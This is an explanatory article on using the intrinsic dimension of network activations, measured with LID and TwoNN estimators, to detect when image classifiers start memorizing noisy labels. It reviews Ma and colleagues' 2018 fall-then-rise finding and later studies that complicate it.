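# Intrinsic dimension during training as a signal that a network is memorizing noisy labels

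## What noisy labels, memorization and intrinsic dimension are

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to describe them without much loss. Machine-learning researchers measure it on the activation vectors inside a neural network, and can repeat the measurement during training. One use of these measurements is to detect when a network has begun to memorize wrong labels. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2018) proposed this use in *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels*, after they saw the dimension fall and then rise in networks trained on data with some wrong labels. Detecting memorization is useful in practice because large datasets often get their labels from crowd workers or online searches, and nobody knows which of those labels are wrong.

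A classifier learns from a training set, which is a collection of labelled examples. This literature often uses two image collections, MNIST, which holds handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which holds small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Both have ten classes. Training goes through the set many times, and each full pass is an epoch. The network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one vector of numbers into another. The vector that a layer produces for an input is that input's representation at that layer. The last layer gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Most work on dimension measures it at the second-to-last layer. Test accuracy is the share of correct predictions on examples that the network never trained on.

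### Wrong labels and how networks fit them

Researchers usually study noisy labels by taking a dataset with good labels and corrupting some of them, so that they know which ones are wrong. They choose the training examples to corrupt at random, and the share they choose is called the noise rate. Under symmetric noise, the new label is equally likely to be any of the wrong classes. Ma and colleagues did this to 40% of their training labels, replacing each with one of the nine incorrect classes. Under pair-flip noise, each class has one fixed wrong class, so a corrupted 3 might always become a 4.

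Pair-flip noise is harder than symmetric noise at a similar rate, because all the mislabeled examples of a class get the same wrong label. *Co-teaching* (2018), which introduced a training method for noisy labels, tested both kinds on MNIST. A network trained the ordinary way ended with a test accuracy of 66.1% under 50% symmetric noise but only 56.5% under 45% pair-flip noise. The pair-flip rate has to stay below one half, because above that the wrong label is more common than the right one within a class, and the network has no basis in the data for preferring the right one.

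Some papers use "symmetric" a little differently and draw the new label from all the classes, including the true one. With ten classes, a nominal rate of 40% then leaves about 36% of the labels wrong. The difference matters when every label is replaced, as Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) did with the MNIST training set in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*. Test accuracy was 10.1%, about chance, when they drew from all ten classes, and 0.5% when they drew only from the nine wrong classes. The second result is far below chance because a label that is always wrong still carries information about which class an image does not belong to.

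Networks can fit labels that have nothing to do with the images. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained standard networks without changing any settings. A small version of the Inception network reached 100% training accuracy with both random and true labels, but its test accuracy was 9.78% with random labels and 85.75% with true ones. The random labels took only slightly longer to fit. On ImageNet, which has over a million images and a thousand classes, a larger network still fitted 95.2% of the random labels. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks fitted the whole training set at every noise rate, while test error rose steadily with the noise toward 90%, the error rate of random guessing.

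Training accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether a network has learned a pattern or memorized the labels. The result also rules out the explanation that networks generalize because they can express only simple rules. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, a network with that limit would have failed to fit the random labels.

Memorization here means fitting a training label that cannot be predicted from what other examples share. If labels are random, the network can only fit them by memorizing. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) used the behaviour of networks trained on noise as a working definition of memorization, and tested whether networks behave the same way on real data. They trained a small network for one epoch from each of 100 random starts and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples.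 With real data, the network got many examples right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time. With random data, the examples differed much less. Some real examples seem to be easy because they fit a pattern that the network learns quickly. If the network simply stored examples one by one, we would expect none to be easier than the rest.

In their second experiment, which bears more directly on noisy labels, Arpit and colleagues randomized between 20% and 80% of the training labels. Accuracy on held-out examples peaked before training accuracy got high, and then fell, because the networks learned the shared patterns first and fitted the noise afterwards. They also counted how many held-out images lay so close to a boundary between classes that a tiny change to the pixels could flip the prediction. That share rose sharply as the networks began to fit the noise. This suggests that fitting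 wrong labels takes a more intricate boundary, and it was some evidence, as early as 2017, that memorization has a geometric effect.

The reason for this order is easiest to see in a simpler model, because the argument doesn't require a deep network. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) proves that both phases occur in a linear classifier separating two round clouds of points, provided that the number of coordinates is large and close to the number of examples. At the start, every example has about the same influence on the weight updates. Most labels are right, so the average update moves the classifier toward the correct boundary, and its predictions improve even on the examples with wrong labels. But once it predicts a clean example well, that example stops influencing the updates. The mislabeled examples, whose labels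 now disagree with the classifier's predictions, gain influence and come to dominate. With enough coordinates, the space has spare directions for fitting these examples one at a time, and the classifier eventually memorizes them all.

### The memorized fraction

Memorization of noisy labels is easy to measure when the true labels are known. Liu and colleagues sorted predictions on corrupted training examples by whether they matched the true class, the assigned wrong label or neither. Baygorrea and Gomes use the first two categories to define the retained fraction, R, as the share of corrupted training examples for which the network still predicts the true class, and the memorized fraction, M, as the share for which it predicts the assigned wrong label.

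The MNIST runs with 40% symmetric noise followed the usual course. After 5 epochs, R was 0.957 and M was at most 0.03, so the network was correcting nearly all the wrong labels. M passed 0.1 around epoch 12 and 0.5 around epoch 20, and reached 0.98 after 200 epochs. Test accuracy peaked at 96.5% around epoch 5 and ended at 65.9%, so the best time to stop training was some time before memorization was visible in M.

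M and R need not add up to one, since a network in the middle of the change may predict a third class. Under 80% noise, the share of such predictions reached 0.36 around epoch 16. M can also be high without any memorization. Under 40% pair-flip noise, it was already 0.21 after one epoch, but Baygorrea and Gomes calculate that 0.19 of this was chance, because the network had learned to confuse each class with the next one for clean and corrupted examples alike. They offer a corrected version of M that subtracts the chance level.

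M is limited because computing it requires the true labels, which someone with only a noisy dataset does not have. Intrinsic dimension requires only the representations and no labels, which is the main reason to ask whether it can stand in for M.

### Dimension from the distances between neighbours

Points with many coordinates can sometimes be described by fewer. The label on a tin can is a surface in three-dimensional space, but two numbers, the height and the angle, fix any position on it. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) uses a cylinder like this to distinguish the ambient dimension, here three, from the intrinsic dimension, here two. The manifold hypothesis is the assumption that real data lie on or near such a lower-dimensional surface.

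The ambient dimension of a network layer is its number of units, and the intrinsic dimension is usually far smaller. In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) measured an intrinsic dimension of about 18 in the last hidden layer of VGG-16, an image classifier with 4,096 units in that layer. The surface the data lie on is also strongly curved, so a flat subspace needed about 200 dimensions to capture 90% of the variance in the same layer. The methods relevant here therefore use small neighbourhoods, where curvature has little effect.

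They start from the way volume grows. Double the radius of a disc and its area grows fourfold; double the radius of a ball and its volume grows eightfold. In D dimensions the volume grows as the radius to the power D, so two radii and the two volumes that go with them are enough to recover the dimension:

D = ln(V2/V1) / ln(r2/r1)

A cloud of points has no volume, so we estimate its dimension by counting the points within a given distance instead. If 10 points lie within distance 1 of some reference point and 80 lie within distance 2, doubling the distance multiplies the count by 8, and the estimated dimension is D = ln 8 / ln 2 = 3.

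Local intrinsic dimension, or LID, is the same idea for a vanishingly small step. Let F(r) be the probability that another data point lies within distance r of the reference point. The LID at distance r is r·F′(r)/F(r), and the LID of the point is the limit as r goes to zero. LID is the percentage by which the number of neighbours grows when the radius grows by one percent. If points are spread evenly over a D-dimensional surface, F(r) is proportional to r^D, and the LID is exactly D.

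In other cases LID need not be a count of coordinates, and it can even exceed the ambient dimension. Chelly, Houle and colleagues (2026) construct three sets of points in the plane, with LIDs of 1, 2 and 4, in *Unsupervised Feature Selection Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*. Each set has about 120 points inside a circle. Enlarging the radius by a factor of 1.4 brings the count to roughly 170 in the first set, 235 in the second and 460 in the third. The third set's LID exceeds the plane's two dimensions because its points get denser away from the centre and F depends only on distances. A point in a gap, with many others farther away, will get a high LID even if the data have few coordinates.

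The estimator that Ma and colleagues use takes the distances r_1, …, r_k from a point to its k nearest neighbours, the largest of which is r_max. It comes from maximum likelihood, that is, from choosing the dimension under which the observed distances are most probable. Suppose that the share of these neighbours within distance r is (r/r_max) to the power D. The log-likelihood of the k distances is then k·ln D + D·Σ ln(r_i/r_max), plus terms without D. Its slope is zero where k/D = −Σ ln(r_i/r_max), and solving for D gives

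LID ≈ −1 / [ (1/k) · Σ ln(r_i/r_max) ]

In words, take the logarithm of each distance divided by the largest, average these, invert the average and drop the minus sign. Four neighbours are too few for a serious estimate but enough to do by hand:

| Distances | Divided by the largest | Natural logarithms | Mean | Estimated LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | −1.386, −0.693, −0.288, 0 | −0.592 | 1.7 |
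| 3, 3.5, 3.8, 4 | 0.75, 0.875, 0.95, 1 | −0.288, −0.134, −0.051, 0 | −0.118 | 8.5 |

The farthest neighbour is at distance 4 in both rows, but in the second row the other neighbours are all nearly as far away, as one should expect in a space of many dimensions. Halving a disc's radius leaves a quarter of its area, but halving the radius of a ten-dimensional ball leaves only about a thousandth of its volume. Nearly all the volume is close to the outer edge, so nearly all the neighbours are there too. Chelly and colleagues call this property indiscriminability. Where LID is high, distance is a poor way to tell near points from far ones, because a slightly larger radius takes in many more of them. If all k distances are equal, every logarithm is zero and the estimate is undefined, so they add neighbours until two of the distances differ.

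The formula uses only ratios of distances, so distances of 2, 4, 6 and 8 give 1.7, just as 1, 2, 3 and 4 do. If training doubles all the activations in a layer, the LID does not change. This helps when tracking the LID over many epochs, because a change in it cannot come from the overall size of the activations. However, stretching the representation more in some directions than in others can change the estimate.

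To get a value for the whole network at a given epoch, Ma and colleagues average the estimates for many examples. Searching the full dataset for neighbours takes a lot of computation, so they draw ten random batches of 128 examples, look for each example's neighbours within its own batch, and take the ordinary mean of the 1,280 estimates. According to *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025), Levina and Bickel, who derived an estimator of this kind from nearest-neighbour distances, also used the ordinary mean, although the maximum-likelihood value for a whole dataset is the harmonic mean. The two means differ when estimates vary between points. For the two rows of the table, the ordinary mean is 5.1 and the harmonic mean is 2.8. With the ordinary mean, a minority of points whose neighbours are at nearly equal distances can raise the curve for the entire network.

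TwoNN, a second common estimator, uses only two neighbours per point. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, divide the distance to each point's second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest to get a ratio μ. If the density of points is roughly constant over that short range, μ follows a Pareto law that doesn't depend on that density. Its probability density is d·μ^−(d+1) for μ of at least 1, where d is the intrinsic dimension. The share of points with a ratio below μ is then 1 − μ^−d, and d can be found by fitting a straight line to the logarithms. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) restates a shortcut in which d is about log 2 divided by the log of the median ratio. A median of 1.41 gives two dimensions, and a median of 1.07 gives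 about ten. TwoNN gives one number for a whole set of points rather than one per point, and Ansuini and colleagues treat its values above about 20 as lower bounds.

### The intrinsic dimension of a network's weights

"Intrinsic dimension" also has another meaning in machine learning, and the two are easy to confuse because both involve memorized labels. In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) asked how many adjustable numbers a network needs to solve a task. They started the network at random weights and let training change those weights only within a randomly chosen subspace of d dimensions. Then they raised d until the network reached 90% of the performance it reached with normal training. That value of d is the intrinsic dimension of the task for that network.

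For a fully connected network on MNIST, the intrinsic dimension was about 750, out of 199,210 weights, and it hardly changed when Li and colleagues made the network wider or deeper. With shuffled labels, it was about 190,000. The 90% threshold for shuffled labels refers to training accuracy, because test accuracy stays at chance. Memorizing the labels of the 50,000 training images therefore required about 3.8 adjustable parameters per label. Smaller shuffled sets required more per label, which suggests that the network learns something it can reuse across labels even when they have no pattern.

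This number describes the weights, while LID and TwoNN describe the cloud of activation vectors that the weights produce. Li and colleagues also distinguish their measure from the intrinsic dimension of a dataset. An increase from 750 to 190,000 in the weight-space measure therefore does not imply that the dimension of the activations rises too. The weight-space measure, as they define it, also can't be used to monitor a network during training, because finding it takes many separate training runs at different values of d and yields a single figure for the task rather than one for each epoch.

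## The 2018 finding: dimension falls, then rises, when labels are wrong

LID takes little enough compute to recalculate after every training epoch. Ma and colleagues did this for networks trained with correct labels and for networks trained with some wrong ones, and the LID curves had different shapes.

### The two curves

The networks were convolutional, meaning they pass small filters over an image, and had five layers for MNIST and twelve for CIFAR-10. Ma and colleagues trained one version of each with clean labels and another with 40% symmetric noise. They measured LID at the second-to-last layer and averaged it over ten batches of 128 test images.

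With clean labels, LID fell during training while test accuracy rose, and then both levelled off. With noisy labels, LID also fell at first, though not as far, and then climbed, while test accuracy rose and then fell. Ma and colleagues call the fall in LID dimensionality compression and the later rise dimensionality expansion. They interpret the expansion as overfitting to the wrong labels.

Wrong labels made these networks much less accurate by the end of training. In later experiments on the same datasets, ordinary training with 40% label noise ended with a test accuracy of 68.5% on MNIST and 73.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 99.2% and 89.3% with clean labels.

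Ma and colleagues saw similar trends in a 6-layer network trained on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and in a 44-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs like CIFAR-10's but 100 classes. They mention both results in one sentence and show no curves.

Luo, Zhu and Pfister (2019), in *A Simple yet Effective Baseline for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*, repeated the measurement on CIFAR-10 with 60% noise, again with 1,280 test images, to compare training methods designed for noisy labels. LID fell and then rose under bootstrapping, which trains on a mixture of the given label and the network's own prediction, and under forward correction, which adjusts the predictions by an estimate of how often each class is mislabeled as another. LID was lowest under their own method, which penalizes a network when small changes to the input change its predictions.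 This method also had the lowest test error at this noise rate, 6.4%, compared with 29.4% for bootstrapping and 27.6% for forward correction, although the 6.4% came from a larger network.

### The migration explanation

In the slides for their conference talk, Ma and colleagues offer the intuition that if learning compresses each class into a simple shape, a class should compress easily when its labels are clean but not when it includes mislabeled images. The paper explains this in more detail by following a single mislabeled example through training.

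Early in training, the representation of a cat photograph mislabeled "ship" lies among those of other cats, because the images look alike. Each epoch then moves it toward the cluster of ships, so its neighbourhood gradually loses cats and gains ships. But the photograph still has the features of a cat, so it is an outlier among the ships. If the ships lay on a flat sheet, the cat would be slightly above it, and describing that neighbourhood would take an extra coordinate. Ma and colleagues argue that the space around the mislabeled point has to become higher-dimensional to accommodate it, which raises the LID estimate there.

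The network doesn't have to move a correctly labelled cat away from the other cats, and if the cat's neighbours are mostly clean, it can represent the cat in a low-dimensional neighbourhood. Stopping early leaves the mislabelled cat among the other cats, which on this account is why the network generalizes better before the expansion. Ma and colleagues add that dimension should eventually rise with clean labels too, if training continues long enough for the network to overfit.

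They argue this in words, but a short calculation shows that an outlier really can have a high LID. Suppose that the ships are spread evenly over a flat sheet of D dimensions and the cat is at height h above it. The ships within distance r of the cat then fill a disc on the sheet with radius √(r² − h²), so their number is proportional to (r² − h²)^(D/2). Putting this into the definition of LID gives

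LID at distance r = D · r² / (r² − h²)

For a ship on the sheet, h is zero and the LID is D. For the cat, the LID is twice D when r is 1.41 times h, and a third higher than D when r is twice h. With a much larger radius, the difference disappears. The explanation therefore works only if the neighbours used in the estimate lie within a radius not much larger than h. It also implies that the LID should rise most around the corrupted examples, since one stray cat barely affects the distances between ships.

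Ma and colleagues support their account with an analogy to adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier go wrong. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that LID tends to be higher around such images. Training on a wrong label pushes a point into the region of a wrong class, much as the attacker does. The analogy makes the mechanism plausible, but its evidence comes from adversarial images rather than mislabeled training examples.

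The 2018 results also don't show how asymmetric noise affects dimension. With pair-flip noise, all the mislabeled cats would move to the same cloud, that of the ships. They might then be one another's neighbours, so they need not have the high LID of a lone outlier.

### Test images have no wrong labels

The migration explanation is about training examples with wrong labels, but the published curves come from test images. A test image has no training label, so training doesn't pull it directly toward a wrong cloud. Each point on the curve is computed from 1,280 neighbourhoods that contain only test images, so no corrupted training examples are included.

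The explanation may still hold indirectly. The network applies the same weights to every image, so the changes that move a mislabeled cat toward the ships will also move test images that resemble it. The fall in test accuracy is evidence that something like this happens. At the final MNIST accuracy of 68.5%, the network misclassifies about 40 images in a test batch of 128, and many of these may be outliers in the cloud they have joined. On this reading, the rise in LID on test images is a side effect of memorization. Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026) likewise caution in *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* that test-image curves of their own geometric measure do not directly locate memorization in the corrupted training examples.

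In their later experiments, Ma and colleagues did compute LID from batches of 128 training examples, of which about 51 would be corrupted at 40% noise, but they again averaged over the whole batch. An average LID of 6 could mean that every example has an LID near 6, or that clean examples are at 4 and corrupted ones at 9. Only the second case would support the migration account. Ma and colleagues had corrupted the labels themselves, so they could have plotted the two groups separately, but they did not.

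### Cuts in the learning rate

The timing of the turn has another possible cause. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and researchers often start with a high rate and cut it at fixed epochs. In their later experiments, Ma and colleagues started at 0.1 and divided the rate by ten at each cut:

| Dataset | Total epochs | Cuts after epochs |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST and SVHN | 50 | 20, 40 |
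| CIFAR-10 | 120 | 40, 80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 80, 120, 160 |

The description of the original curves gives neither the learning-rate schedule nor the epoch when LID began to rise, so it doesn't show whether the rise began at a learning-rate cut.

The possibility is serious because a high learning rate holds memorization back. *Joint Optimization Framework for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2018) compared two constant learning rates over 120 epochs on CIFAR-10 with noisy labels. At a rate of 0.02, test accuracy was high early on, then declined as the network fitted the wrong labels. At 0.2, it stayed high throughout. In a 600-epoch run that started at 0.2, with the rate cut after epochs 200 and 400, the network eventually fitted the wrong labels even at a noise rate of 90%.

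*Unleashing the Potential of Regularization Strategies in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) found a similar effect at a learning rate of 0.1, the same rate at which Ma and colleagues started. The loss, which measures how badly the predictions miss the given labels, fell for clean examples and stayed high for corrupted ones. In *Learning to Combat Noisy Labels via Classification Margins* (2021), the network had already begun to memorize wrong labels around the time its test accuracy peaked, but cutting the learning rate at epoch 75 allowed it to memorize many more.

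However, both phases of learning can occur without a cut in the learning rate, at least in simpler, fully connected networks. In their main MNIST runs, Baygorrea and Gomes kept the learning rate constant and used Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. Memorization still began by about epoch 12 at every noise rate from 20% to 80%, and was half complete by about epoch 23. These results don't directly show when LID would change from falling to rising.

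The clean-label curves also suggest that a learning-rate cut alone is not enough to raise LID in these networks. Ma and colleagues describe the two versions of each network as differing in their labels, which suggests that both had the same schedule. If so, any cut happened in both versions, but LID rose in only the version with wrong labels. A cut could still determine when the network starts to fit the wrong labels, in which case the turning point would reflect the schedule more than the data.

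The repetition by Luo and colleagues does not resolve this. Their main experiments lower the learning rate smoothly, but they say their LID comparison followed the 2018 paper's setup. A clear test would track LID at a constant learning rate, or move the learning-rate cut and see whether the turning point moves with it.

### What LID measures in a batch of 128

Ma and colleagues note that a batch estimate can replace a full-dataset estimate only if the batch is large enough for a point's k nearest neighbours to remain close to it. Their settings probably do not meet this condition. They do not discuss this problem, and the calculation below is an inference from their settings.

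A batch of 128 images from ten equally common classes has about 13 per class. The later experiments used k = 20, so an image with 12 others from its own class in the batch must have at least eight neighbours from other classes. Once the network has separated the classes, those eight are far away, and the farthest of them sets r_max in the formula.

If the twelve companions are at distance 1 and the other eight neighbours are at distance 10, ln(distance/r_max) is −2.303 for the twelve and zero for the eight. The mean is −1.38, so the estimated LID is 0.72. If the eight move to distance 2, the mean becomes −0.416 and the estimate more than triples to 2.4, although nothing has changed inside the class.

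In a real class cloud, the companions are not all at the same distance. If they fill a ball of D dimensions and radius 1 around the image, the average logarithm of their distances is −1/D. With the other eight neighbours at distance R, the estimate is then about

LID ≈ 1 / [0.6 · (1/D + ln R)]

where 0.6 is the share of the twenty neighbours that belong to the image's own class. This lets us compare the effect of the dimension inside the class with the effect of the distance between classes:

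| Distance R to the other classes | Estimate if D = 5 | Estimate if D = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 1.2 | 4.4 | 5.9 |

Doubling the dimension inside the class hardly changes the estimate when the classes are far apart, whereas bringing the other classes closer changes it severalfold. The batch estimate therefore partly measures how well the network separates the classes. The dimension of the class itself has much influence only when the classes nearly touch, and even then the estimate is too low.

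This gives a second possible explanation for the noisy-label curve. LID could fall at first because the network is separating the classes, and rise later because fitting the wrong labels mixes them again. This would also explain why the curve for test images turns, since Arpit and colleagues found that more held-out images lie close to a class boundary once a network begins to fit noise. If so, LID would still respond to memorization, but a direct measure of class separation might serve the same purpose.

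Two observations complicate the argument. Ma and colleagues report that the training method they built on the curve is fairly insensitive to k on CIFAR-10. This makes it less likely that the turn appears only at k = 20, although they tested how well the method worked, not the shape of the LID curve. On CIFAR-100, a batch of 128 has only about one image per class, so nearly all the neighbours come from other classes at every stage of training. The estimate there depends mostly on how the hundred classes lie relative to one another, so the contrast between twelve near neighbours and eight far ones cannot explain the similar trend.

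### Shuffled labels and TwoNN

Ansuini and colleagues used settings less prone to this problem. They measured dimension with TwoNN on 2,000 MNIST test images, about 200 per class. TwoNN uses only each point's two nearest neighbours, and with this many images per class, both will usually come from the point's own class if the network separates the classes well.

The network had two convolutional layers, a last hidden layer of 128 units and an output layer of ten. It was trained once on the correct labels and once with the labels shuffled among the images. With shuffled labels, it memorized the whole training set.

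They then compared the dimension at each layer of the two finished networks. The images had a dimension of about 13. With correct labels, the dimension fell layer by layer toward the output. With shuffled labels, it grew considerably in the second half of the network and remained high in the last hidden layer. In the output layer it came close to 10, the maximum for a layer of ten units. Ansuini and colleagues give a bound for successful classifiers under which ten classes could fit into as few as 3.3 dimensions, because n dimensions with two values each can distinguish 2^n classes.

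Ansuini and colleagues used a different estimator from Ma and colleagues, which makes it less likely that high dimension after memorization is just a product of small batches and twenty neighbours. This is a good reason to take their result seriously, although a conference reviewer of their paper thought the result added little to what Ma and colleagues had found.

Ansuini and colleagues measured both networks only after training, so the comparison does not show a turning point. It also does not show that memorization raised the dimension in the last hidden layer. With every label shuffled, there was no shared pattern to learn, so the network may never have compressed the classes in the first place. The training settings also differed. The network with correct labels trained for 200 epochs without momentum, which carries part of each weight update over into the next. The one with shuffled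 labels trained for 500 epochs with strong momentum and a slightly higher learning rate.

In a different experiment, Ansuini and colleagues found evidence against using the turn as a detector. They trained a version of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with correct labels and a low learning rate, and measured the dimension of the last hidden layer at short intervals over roughly the first seven epochs, using 500 images from each class. The dimension dropped sharply and then rose slowly, although the network did not overfit substantially. Ma and colleagues had seen no rise with clean labels on the same dataset, but they used a different network and estimator. Ansuini and colleagues concluded that dimension in the last hidden layer is not always a reliable sign that overfitting has begun, and that its reliability may depend on the architecture and the data. When label quality is unknown, a rise in dimension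 during training is therefore not enough to show that the network is memorizing wrong labels.

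## Class by class in CIFAR-100: where memorization changes dimension

An average over a whole batch cannot show which examples raise the dimension. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, measured each class separately at every layer, before and after memorization, and kept the examples with random labels apart from the rest. In the last layers, the dimension of the clouds of memorized examples fell as the network fitted their wrong labels, the opposite of what the 2018 LID curves might suggest.

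Their main network was VGG-16, which they trained on CIFAR-100 with random labels on half of the training images. They stopped after 1,000 epochs or once training accuracy passed 99%. They used the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.0001 and report no learning-rate cuts, so a cut is unlikely to have caused the changes they saw.

### Four groups of examples

Stephenson and colleagues call the examples with random labels "permuted", and analysed them twice, once under the random label and once under the true one:

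| Group | Images | Label in training | Label that defines the class clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpermuted | Training images that kept their labels | True | True |
| Permuted | Training images with random labels | Random | Random |
| Restored | The same images as the permuted group | Random | True |
| Test | Images outside the training set | None | True |

A photograph of a fox labeled "tractor" belongs to the tractor cloud in the permuted group and to the fox cloud in the restored group, but its representation is the same vector in both.

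With 100 classes, about one in a hundred random labels is correct by chance, and Stephenson and colleagues left these examples in the permuted group.

### Dimension, radius and capacity of a class cloud

Their measurements are based on how easily a plane can separate the class clouds. Suppose a layer has N units and P clouds, and a coin flip assigns each whole cloud to one of two sides. With many units, a plane can nearly always separate the two sides, and with few units it almost never can. The capacity is the value of P/N at which a plane can separate about half of these random splits, so a higher capacity means the classes are easier to separate.

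Capacity has a floor, reached when the examples in a cloud have nothing in common. In N dimensions, a plane can typically split up to 2N unrelated points. P clouds of M unrelated examples are as hard to split as P·M separate points, so the floor is 2/M. Stephenson and colleagues used 50 examples per class, which gives a floor of 0.04.

The radius and dimension describe the part of a cloud that affects separation. The separating plane with the widest margin depends on a few points at the cloud's edge, which the theory combines into one anchor point. The anchor point moves when the other clouds move. The radius is the typical distance of the anchor points from the cloud's centre, relative to the centre's distance from the origin. The dimension is roughly the number of directions in which the anchor points spread.

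The dimension is the average of (t·ŝ)² over random vectors t with independent standard normal coordinates, where ŝ is the unit vector toward t's anchor point. In a round ball of D dimensions, ŝ lies along t, so the average is the mean squared length of t, which is D.

For round clouds in random positions, radius R and dimension D determine the capacity. When R√D is above about 2, the formula is very close to

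1 / capacity = (1 + R²·D) / (1 + R²)

With a radius of 1, cutting the dimension from 20 to 5 raises the capacity from 0.10 to 0.33. With a dimension of 20, cutting the radius from 1 to 0.5 raises the capacity from 0.10 to 0.21. Real clouds also have correlated centres, which lower the capacity.

The class-cloud dimension differs from LID because it depends on which vectors count as one class and on the outer shape of the whole cloud. LID depends on the distances from a point to its neighbours, without labels, so it would be identical for the permuted and restored groups as a whole. If a class lay along a thread winding through many dimensions, its LID would be close to 1, but its class-cloud dimension could be much higher.

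### The best epoch and the final epoch

At the epoch with the highest test accuracy, the early layers showed no difference between the unpermuted, restored and test clouds. Deeper in the network, the classes became easier to separate in all three types of cloud, and the clouds' radius and dimension fell. The restored clouds looked like the test clouds, so the network was grouping a fox mislabeled "tractor" with other foxes. The permuted clouds stayed near the capacity floor.

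By the final epoch, the permuted clouds had capacity well above the floor in the last convolutional layers and the layers after them, and their radius and dimension had fallen. In the same layers, the restored clouds had less capacity than at the best epoch. The early layers had separated them by true class, but the late layers tangled them again. The test clouds changed similarly, while the unpermuted clouds remained easy to separate.

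The early layers hardly changed between the two epochs. Even after the network had memorized the random labels, these layers still grouped images by their true class.

Stephenson and colleagues found a similar pattern in other networks. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the permuted clouds stayed at the floor until the last two layers. In AlexNet, they became separable in the last three layers, but less strongly. ResNet-18 showed the same pattern on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, even though it had memorized only part of the dataset when training ended. In a fully connected network with five hidden layers, trained on artificial data, the permuted clouds began to grow more separable earlier, after the second layer.

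### How the grouping affects the result

Memorization can therefore raise or lower the dimension of a class cloud, depending on whether images are grouped by assigned or true label. The size of the change depends on the layer. When the network moves a fox mislabeled "tractor" toward the tractors, the cloud of images labelled "tractor" can become more compact while the cloud of true foxes becomes harder to separate.

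This is compatible with the rise in LID that Ma and colleagues saw, because they measured test images, whose clouds became tangled in the late layers here too. The tangling also fits the suspicion that their batch estimate rose partly because the classes moved closer together.

The migration explanation fits the results less well. It treats a memorized example as an outlier that needs an extra dimension, but by the final epoch the permuted examples of each label had formed their own compact clouds. The explanation might still hold partway through memorization, but comparing the best and final epochs cannot show whether it does.

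Grouping also affects the result with a cruder measure. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) counted how many linear dimensions capture 99% of the variance in each class cloud. The count rose with the noise rate when they grouped the training images by true label. When they used the assigned label instead, it rose in fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but fell in AlexNet on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. These clouds mix clean and corrupted examples, so they don't match any of the four groups above, but they show that the direction of the change can differ between networks and datasets even when the grouping is the same.

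### Why random labels have little influence at first

Stephenson and colleagues also explain why the network ignores the permuted examples early on. Their argument extends the one for linear classifiers to deep networks near their random starting weights. It splits the gradient, which gives the direction and size of each weight update, into a part that depends on the labels and a part that does not. For the weight from unit β in the second-to-last layer to the output for class α, the gradient is

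−mean[ y_α · (φ_β − φ̄_β) ] + mean[ p_α · (φ_β − φ̄_β) ]

Here φ_β is the unit's activation for an example and φ̄_β is its average over the dataset. The label y_α is 1 if the example has label α and 0 otherwise, and p_α is the probability the network gives to class α.

At the start, the network gives every class about the same probability for every image, so the second term is close to zero because deviations from an average cancel out. Only examples labeled α contribute to the first term. If α is "fox" and the unit responds to reddish fur, the real foxes all push the weight in the same direction. The permuted examples labeled "fox" are a random sample of all images, so their deviations mostly cancel.

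CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so about 250 permuted examples share each label when half of the labels are random. The average of 250 unrelated deviations is about a sixteenth the size of a typical single deviation. For the label "fox", the contribution from images that really show foxes does not shrink as their number grows.

The measured gradients mostly agreed. Early in training, the label-dependent part of the gradient was much larger for unpermuted examples than for permuted ones, and in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 this difference lasted until about epoch 150. The exception was the last two layers of AlexNet, where permuted examples had a sizeable influence from early on.

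Mislabeled examples account for a larger share of the gradient once the network fits the clean ones. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels. Between epochs 15 and 20, the mislabeled examples contributed about as much gradient as all the clean examples together, and the two gradients pointed in nearly opposite directions.

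The argument about the start of training does not explain why the clouds change mainly in the late layers. Stephenson and colleagues checked whether the gradients vanish before reaching the early layers, but found that they stay large until well after memorization. They leave the abrupt change with depth as an open question.

### Resetting one layer to an earlier epoch

To test whether the late layers cause the damage, Stephenson and colleagues reset the weights of one layer of the trained VGG-16 to their values at an earlier epoch and left the other layers unchanged. When they reset the last convolutional layer, the network reached more than 90% of the test accuracy of the best early-stopped network, with the three fully connected layers after it still at their final weights. Resetting the last layer of AlexNet also recovered much of the lost accuracy, and in ResNet-18 the last two layers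 had this effect.

This is stronger evidence than the cloud measurements because it shows how changing the weights affects accuracy. It shows that late layers matter for test accuracy, but not that they hold the memorized labels.

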